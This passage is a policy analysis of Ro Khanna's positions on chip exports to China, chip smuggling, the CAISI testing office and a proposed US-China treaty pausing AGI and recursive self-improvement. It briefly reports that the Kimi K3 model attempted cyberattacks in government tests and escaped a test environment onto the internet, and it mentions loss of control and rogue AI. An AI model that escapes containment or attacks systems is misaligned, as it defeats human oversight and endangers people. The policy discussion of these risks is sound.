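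Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator think tank, said leading AI researchers had consistently given him two reasons for China's rapid progress: distillation and access to American chips, which Chinese companies use to train their models on what they have distilled. This complicates Khanna's position on older chips. If distillation still takes good hardware, selling Hopper chips to China makes the distillation he warned about easier.

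Khanna then asked whether the government should strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests commercial AI models. Mahmood suggested a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year, and Chan agreed that the work was important. Finally, Khanna asked whether national security itself required "smart regulations" and a strong agency. Chan favoured smart regulation but talked mainly about workers and communities.

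The witnesses gave Khanna more support on testing than on regulation. CAISI cannot impose binding rules on AI companies, so a conservative like Mahmood can support more funding for it without wanting such rules. But Khanna's argument holds for testing, because the government cannot prepare for what a Chinese model might do if no one in government has examined it.

He returned to this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026), complaining that CAISI had lost two leaders in four months. Collin Burns lasted four days in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July. Later in the letter, Khanna asks why the White House "ousted" both men, although he had said that Fall resigned. He also objected that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had called for that research.

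His main example was Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. CAISI and its British counterpart had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Khanna added that it had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August. He asked how the department would handle such models without a permanent director and wanted an answer by 1 September.

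In the same letter, he cited experts who put China only three to six months behind the United States in frontier AI. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a rule that measures the chip advantage in years, since American models were only months ahead even though American hardware was years ahead of Huawei's. Distillation and efficient engineering could each explain part of the difference, and American chips that China already has may explain the rest.

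### Arguments for and against selling

Feith's case against selling starts, like Chhabra's testimony, with China's shortage of compute, which Chinese AI executives acknowledge publicly. He argues that selling China H200s eases that shortage. He also rejects market share in China as a measure of success, because better chips would help Chinese companies train better models and sell AI services in other countries.

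The usual objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Beijing would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks selling chips would make China give up, but it doesn't show that controls have no effect on how fast China's industry develops. A Chinese lab that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to put up with the faults in Huawei's products and help fix them.

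Nvidia has said that China's military has not bought its chips and that the H200 licences the government granted in May 2026 attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

Nvidia also makes a commercial argument. Asked to account for its work with DeepSeek, it described an "ecosystem flywheel" in which developers who build on its chips help improve its products, which attracts more developers. In January 2026, Moolenaar quoted the phrase while accusing Nvidia of giving technical support to a DeepSeek model that the Chinese military later used (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Even if Nvidia's statement about the military is accurate, an army can benefit from the chips without buying any.

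The weak sales undercut both sides' arguments. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing want Chinese labs to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or getting better chips by other routes. If Beijing is rejecting the H200, selling it will neither transform Chinese AI nor keep China dependent on Nvidia. It would also do little to reduce the trade deficit that worried Khanna in 2023.

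Any rule about which chips to sell also assumes that China cannot get the others. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centres. He says a gap in the rules apparently let their overseas subsidiaries buy Blackwells from May 2025 until the Commerce Department issued a clarification a year later. Khanna's two- or three-year wait would not have affected any of those transactions.

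### Whether Khanna has hardened

In September 2026 Khanna joined a letter urging Trump not to make concessions on advanced AI chips in his talks with Xi Jinping. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat on the Select Committee, led it, and 13 other members signed, according to Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America’s AI advantage* (2026). They warned against giving China "our very best AI chips" and said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were up to eight times faster than the older processors it sold there.

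The letter's position on chips matched what Khanna had said in February, but its reasoning was tougher. The signatories called keeping the best chips at home "an effective way to slow down China's AI progress". Khanna had rejected containment in 2023. He did not lead the letter, and it concerned only the most advanced chips, but he signed a letter that aimed to slow China down.

The chip bills before Congress are less useful for working out Khanna's position. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on which he doesn't sit, voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill. Senate Republicans later agreed to add a version of it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, but the defence bill was delayed until after the November elections. The defence bill covers so much that a member's vote on it would be weak evidence of their view on chips. Industry groups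 whose members include Nvidia want the tracking bill left out, and argue that it would make foreign customers distrust American products.

Chip smuggling drew much more attention that autumn. In November Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. The board reinstated him after Trump intervened. "The issue is not Jensen's personal conduct," Khanna told NBC on 29 November, according to The News International's *Ro Khanna demand answers from Jensen Huang* (2026). He wanted to know whether China had stolen America's most advanced chips, and whether Huang had known about transfers through Megaspeed.

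House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were "regretfully" reaching China through smugglers, and he blamed a many-layered supply chain (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). He argued that Nvidia had not known. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company.

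Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, made the harshest charge against Nvidia when he accused Huang of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). Khanna's questions about Megaspeed raised a similar concern, but after the interview he directed his criticism at the White House. He told CNN that the "biggest thing" Huang had disclosed was a call from Vice President Vance to persuade Nvidia's board to reinstate him (Stanciuc, *Khanna says Vance ‘has a lot to answer for’ after Huang’s testimony*, 2026).

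Khanna also said that someone at the White House had asked Huang to donate to Trump's ballroom, and that Huang gave while the administration was reviewing its chip export policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, put the gift at $25 million and noted that approval of the H200 sales followed soon after. Huang told the lawmakers that the donation and the approval were unconnected. The timing gives Congress a good reason to ask for the records of the export review, but it does not show a connection.

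## His proposal for an AI treaty with China

In September 2026, the month he signed the letter against chip concessions, Khanna began calling for the United States and China to stop developing the most powerful AI. He first asked Chinese companies to stop voluntarily, and soon proposed a binding treaty between the two governments.

### From a voluntary slowdown to a treaty

Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in committing to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing work on more advanced systems until safeguards caught up. None replied by his 22 September deadline, according to Prokerala's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence about whether Beijing would negotiate, because a Chinese company is unlikely to make that commitment to an American congressman without its government's approval, and Khanna could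 not compel them to answer.

On 23 September, the day before Xi Jinping was due at the White House, Khanna held a virtual shadow hearing. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had announced the hearing as a call for an agreement to pace AI development and address shared risks. They named loss of control and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

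Miriam Vogel, chief executive of the nonprofit EqualAI, urged governance across the full life of an AI system. Revell (2026) reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that she cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escalated into crises. Her claim that good governance doesn't slow innovation supports the auditing Khanna wants, but not his case for a pause, which is meant to slow development.

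All eleven of the committee's Democrats urged Trump that day to make AI a central topic with Xi, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) expected AI governance to be on the agenda, and Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda because of fears of catastrophe. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss.

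No treaty followed the summit. In December Khanna said that with Trump in the White House "a comprehensive treaty will not happen tomorrow", according to Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*. In the remarks quoted there, he doesn't mention any smaller AI agreement from the summit, but he opposes the president and might have left out a modest result such as further talks.

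On 29 September he wrote to the three Chinese companies again, this time with detailed questions about their plans. He accused them of censorship, involvement in human rights abuses, support for China's military and illicit distillation of American models. He also said each refusal to cooperate strengthened the case for a treaty. The accusations were an odd way to seek cooperation, and he may have been writing mainly for American readers.

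He also wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking for two formal assessments. One would examine whether the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system. The other would cover what Xi and the Communist Party understand about catastrophic AI risks, including the use of AI to cause biological, chemical or nuclear harm. He urged the intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring China's leading AI laboratories, which they could do without a treaty.

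Khanna argued for the treaty in a Fox News opinion article on 1 October and returned to it at another shadow hearing in early December. The witnesses were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence; Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress. Members planned to ask them about automated cyberattacks, weaknesses in frontier models, China's rapid progress and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

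### The five parts

In December, Khanna summarized the treaty in two sentences, calling for worldwide pauses on recursive self-improvement and on AGI, compulsory kill switches and audits, and verification. His September letters to the Chinese companies are a better guide to what he has in mind, because he asked about each of these subjects in them.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve themselves or their successors, and each round makes the next one easier. The pause would forbid developing such systems. Khanna asked the companies whether they were building any or intended to, and what would stop people from losing control of them. He has not explained how much human involvement would exempt a project from the ban. A laboratory might use a model to write code or suggest experiments for the next model while its researchers approve every step. The ban would cover a lot of ordinary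 AI research if that counts as recursive self-improvement, but otherwise a laboratory could comply by having someone approve work they barely look at.

The pause on AGI would forbid building AI above some level of ability, but Khanna has been inconsistent about the level. In December he spoke of AGI, while the summary published with his Fox News article, *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (2026), refers to a pause on superintelligence. An editor may have written the summary, but Khanna's September letters also treated AGI and superintelligence together, and one warned that humanity might be approaching "the Rubicon of superintelligence or AGI".

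Many researchers use AGI for a system that matches people at most intellectual work and superintelligence for one that far surpasses them. Khanna defines AGI as "AI that exceeds human capabilities", which falls somewhere between the two. AI models already beat people at some tasks, so a treaty would have to specify which abilities count and how to test for them. It would also need a condition for ending the pause. His request to "pace the frontier" called for slowing development until safeguards caught up, but his December summary included no such condition.

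Khanna asked the Chinese companies whether they were developing kill switches, which would let someone disable a highly advanced AI system if people lost control of it. He did not specify whether the company, its government or an international body would hold the switch, or who would decide that people had lost control.

Kill switches are harder to apply to open-weight models, because a switch in the developer's data centre does not affect copies that other people have downloaded. The summary of the Fox News article proposes kill switches for all advanced models. Taken literally, that would end the open release of such models, something all three companies he wrote to have done. He has not said whether he intends that.

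On auditing, he asked how the companies test models before release, whether they screen them for dangerous biological capabilities, and whether they test them in air-gapped environments (on computers with no connection to outside networks). Mandatory audits would presumably make such tests a condition of release, but he has not said who would conduct the audits or what would count as failing. Khanna pointed out to the Commerce Department in August that American and British government testers had already examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. They could do so because Moonshot had released it, but auditors under a treaty would need access before release.

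The fifth part is verification, which is needed to enforce the other four. Khanna proposed that leading US and Chinese scientists form joint working groups to develop the technology for it. He also asked the companies whether they would take part and allow independent inspections. His plan depends partly on tools that the two countries have yet to develop.

### What Congress could do, and what he thought could come sooner

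As a House member, Khanna cannot negotiate a treaty or vote to approve one. The president negotiates treaties, and two thirds of the senators voting must consent. Khanna can try to pass a law that presses the president to negotiate, and he included such a provision in his planned Human Control Over AI Act, which mostly concerns American companies. Under the provision, Congress would ask the administration to discourage China and other rivals from developing dangerous AI by seeking enforceable agreements and using targeted export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Trump could ignore the request because it would not be binding.

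CNBC reported on 28 September that Khanna planned to introduce the bill. No later report of its introduction has been found. If he introduces it in this Congress, it will face the same January deadline as his industrial bank bill.

In December he said the world could not wait two years for a treaty and proposed three areas in which Washington and Beijing could act quickly. The first was automated cyberattacks. He said websites had been going down almost daily for weeks, and cited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that an AI-run botnet (a network of hijacked computers) might bring down the internet in as little as six months. He wanted Xi to stop Chinese companies from automating such attacks and argued that a collapse of critical infrastructure would hurt China as much as America.

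The tests of Kimi K3 support his complaint that some Chinese models have weak safeguards. But better safeguards would not be enough, because people who download an open-weight model can train it to ignore them. Beijing would have to restrict the release of models that are good at hacking, and Chinese developers would lose one of their main ways of winning users abroad. Khanna did not say what the United States would offer in return.

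In his proposal on biology, Khanna said AI could bring new drugs, better diagnostics and perhaps cures for cancer, but might also help someone design a biological weapon, even one aimed at a particular person or group. He wanted each government to restrict access to its own companies' advanced biology models. This is the most practical of his three proposals because each government could start without inspecting the other's laboratories. It would still fail if either country let a company publish a capable model for anyone to download. Khanna did not specify which researchers would keep access.

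The third area was AGI, which he said might exist by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029. "We need to stop AGI while we can," he said. This repeats the second part of his proposed treaty. If a comprehensive treaty is out of reach under Trump, a separate agreement on its most demanding promise is unlikely to come sooner.

### Racing and pausing at once

At the same hearing, Khanna called losing the AI race to China "an economic and national security nightmare". He said Congress had to regulate and tax AI to stop it from wiping away jobs and worsening inequality, and could not do that "if the best AI isn't American". But he said the outcome would be bad whether China or "the tech billionaires" reached AGI first. He wants America to stay ahead of China in AI without either country reaching AGI.

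Beall (2025), of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had offered the committee a way to reconcile those aims. He testified that there were two AI races with China. One is a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. The other is a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". A government could try to win the first while agreeing with its rival to stop the second. Khanna's slogan, "competing with common sense", comes close to this approach.

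But the same laboratories compete in both races, using the same chips and often the same models. A company that wants to sell a better programming assistant may end up building a system that can do AI research. The distinction helps only if negotiators can agree on when a better product becomes too dangerous to build, and Khanna has not defined that point.

His position also depends on both countries sharing the danger. He told the Chinese companies that "neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology". That argument is persuasive for accidents, since a system that escaped human control could cause harm across borders, but less so for a government that expects to keep control and use the system against its rivals. Khanna asked Clayton because he does not know which view Xi holds.

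Chan (2026), the Brookings scholar who testified in April, said Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI as a powerful tool. If so, Beijing could agree to an AGI pause without giving up much, but the bargain would look worse to Washington because American companies would be giving up a goal that the Chinese government did not have. Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, so Khanna had reason to ask for their plans and timelines.

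Khanna also needs America to stay ahead until the pause begins, which is where his aims conflict most. In August he had cited experts who put China only three to six months behind. To keep such a small lead, America has to develop AI quickly, which brings both countries closer to the systems he wants to stop. The close race also gives each country a reason to delay signing until it has finished its next model.

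The treaty's terms would determine what happens to the lead after that. If it sets the same ceiling for both countries, American companies stop when they reach it and Chinese companies can catch up, which would support the objection that China gains when the leader slows down. If it freezes each country where it stands, China stays behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that makes it second permanently, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The export controls in Khanna's planned bill could serve as that kind of threat, but he has not said whether he wants a common ceiling or a freeze.

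A common ceiling seems the more negotiable of the two. It would cost America its lead in the most capable models, but China's shortage of chips would still limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their models. Khanna could accept that outcome if he gave up the claim that Congress can regulate and tax AI only when the best models are American. That claim is too strong. The European Union regulates American models without leading in AI, and Congress forced a Chinese company to sell TikTok or face a ban, over Khanna's objection. Leading does help, though, because foreign models that people can download free are harder to tax or control.

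### Whether anyone could check a pause

Limits on AI models would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count because they are large, serve one purpose and take time to build. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model for customers.

Negotiators could count the hardware instead, since training a frontier model takes thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. A treaty could require countries to declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and record how the chips are used. Khanna has not proposed these measures, but they would fit his call for inspections and new verification technology.

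They would work only if each government knew roughly where the other's chips were. Feith gave the Senate estimates of smuggled chips that differ more than fivefold, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The chip-tracking bill before Congress would help, although its sponsors wrote it to stop smuggling. Recursive self-improvement would be harder to detect than a large training run, because some of the gains could come from better software, without a new data centre that an inspector could notice.

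Khanna answers the objection that Beijing would cheat by saying the treaty should not depend on trust. He accuses Chinese companies of illicitly distilling American models, and he wants American intelligence to watch their laboratories whether or not they admit inspectors. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, conceded before the summit that talks might seem "a fool's errand" given the distrust between the countries, but argued that recent incidents of AI systems going rogue made it more foolish not to try. It did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty.

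That is a good argument for talking, which carries little risk. Signing a pause is riskier, because a country that cheated might have AGI before the other found out, and export controls would by then be too late. A government that feared losing control of AI would have less reason to cheat, so Xi's beliefs about the danger affect whether China would comply as well as whether he would sign.

Some American officials object to the whole approach. After Senator Bernie Sanders included two Chinese experts in a public discussion of AI safety, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard, according to Pekingnology. Bessent was answering Sanders, but his objection also applies to Khanna's treaty, because Beijing would have a say in the treaty's rules. Khanna could reply that American standards do not bind Chinese laboratories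 unless China agrees to them.

The treaty would have to bind American laboratories as well. Khanna described verification as a way "to ensure Beijing plays by these rules", but China would want the same assurance about the United States. Inspectors acceptable to Beijing would need some access to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at a time when Washington was already restricting foreigners' use of some American models. Khanna asked the Chinese companies whether they would admit independent inspectors, but he has yet to say how much access he would give inspectors to the American companies, several of which are in or near his district.
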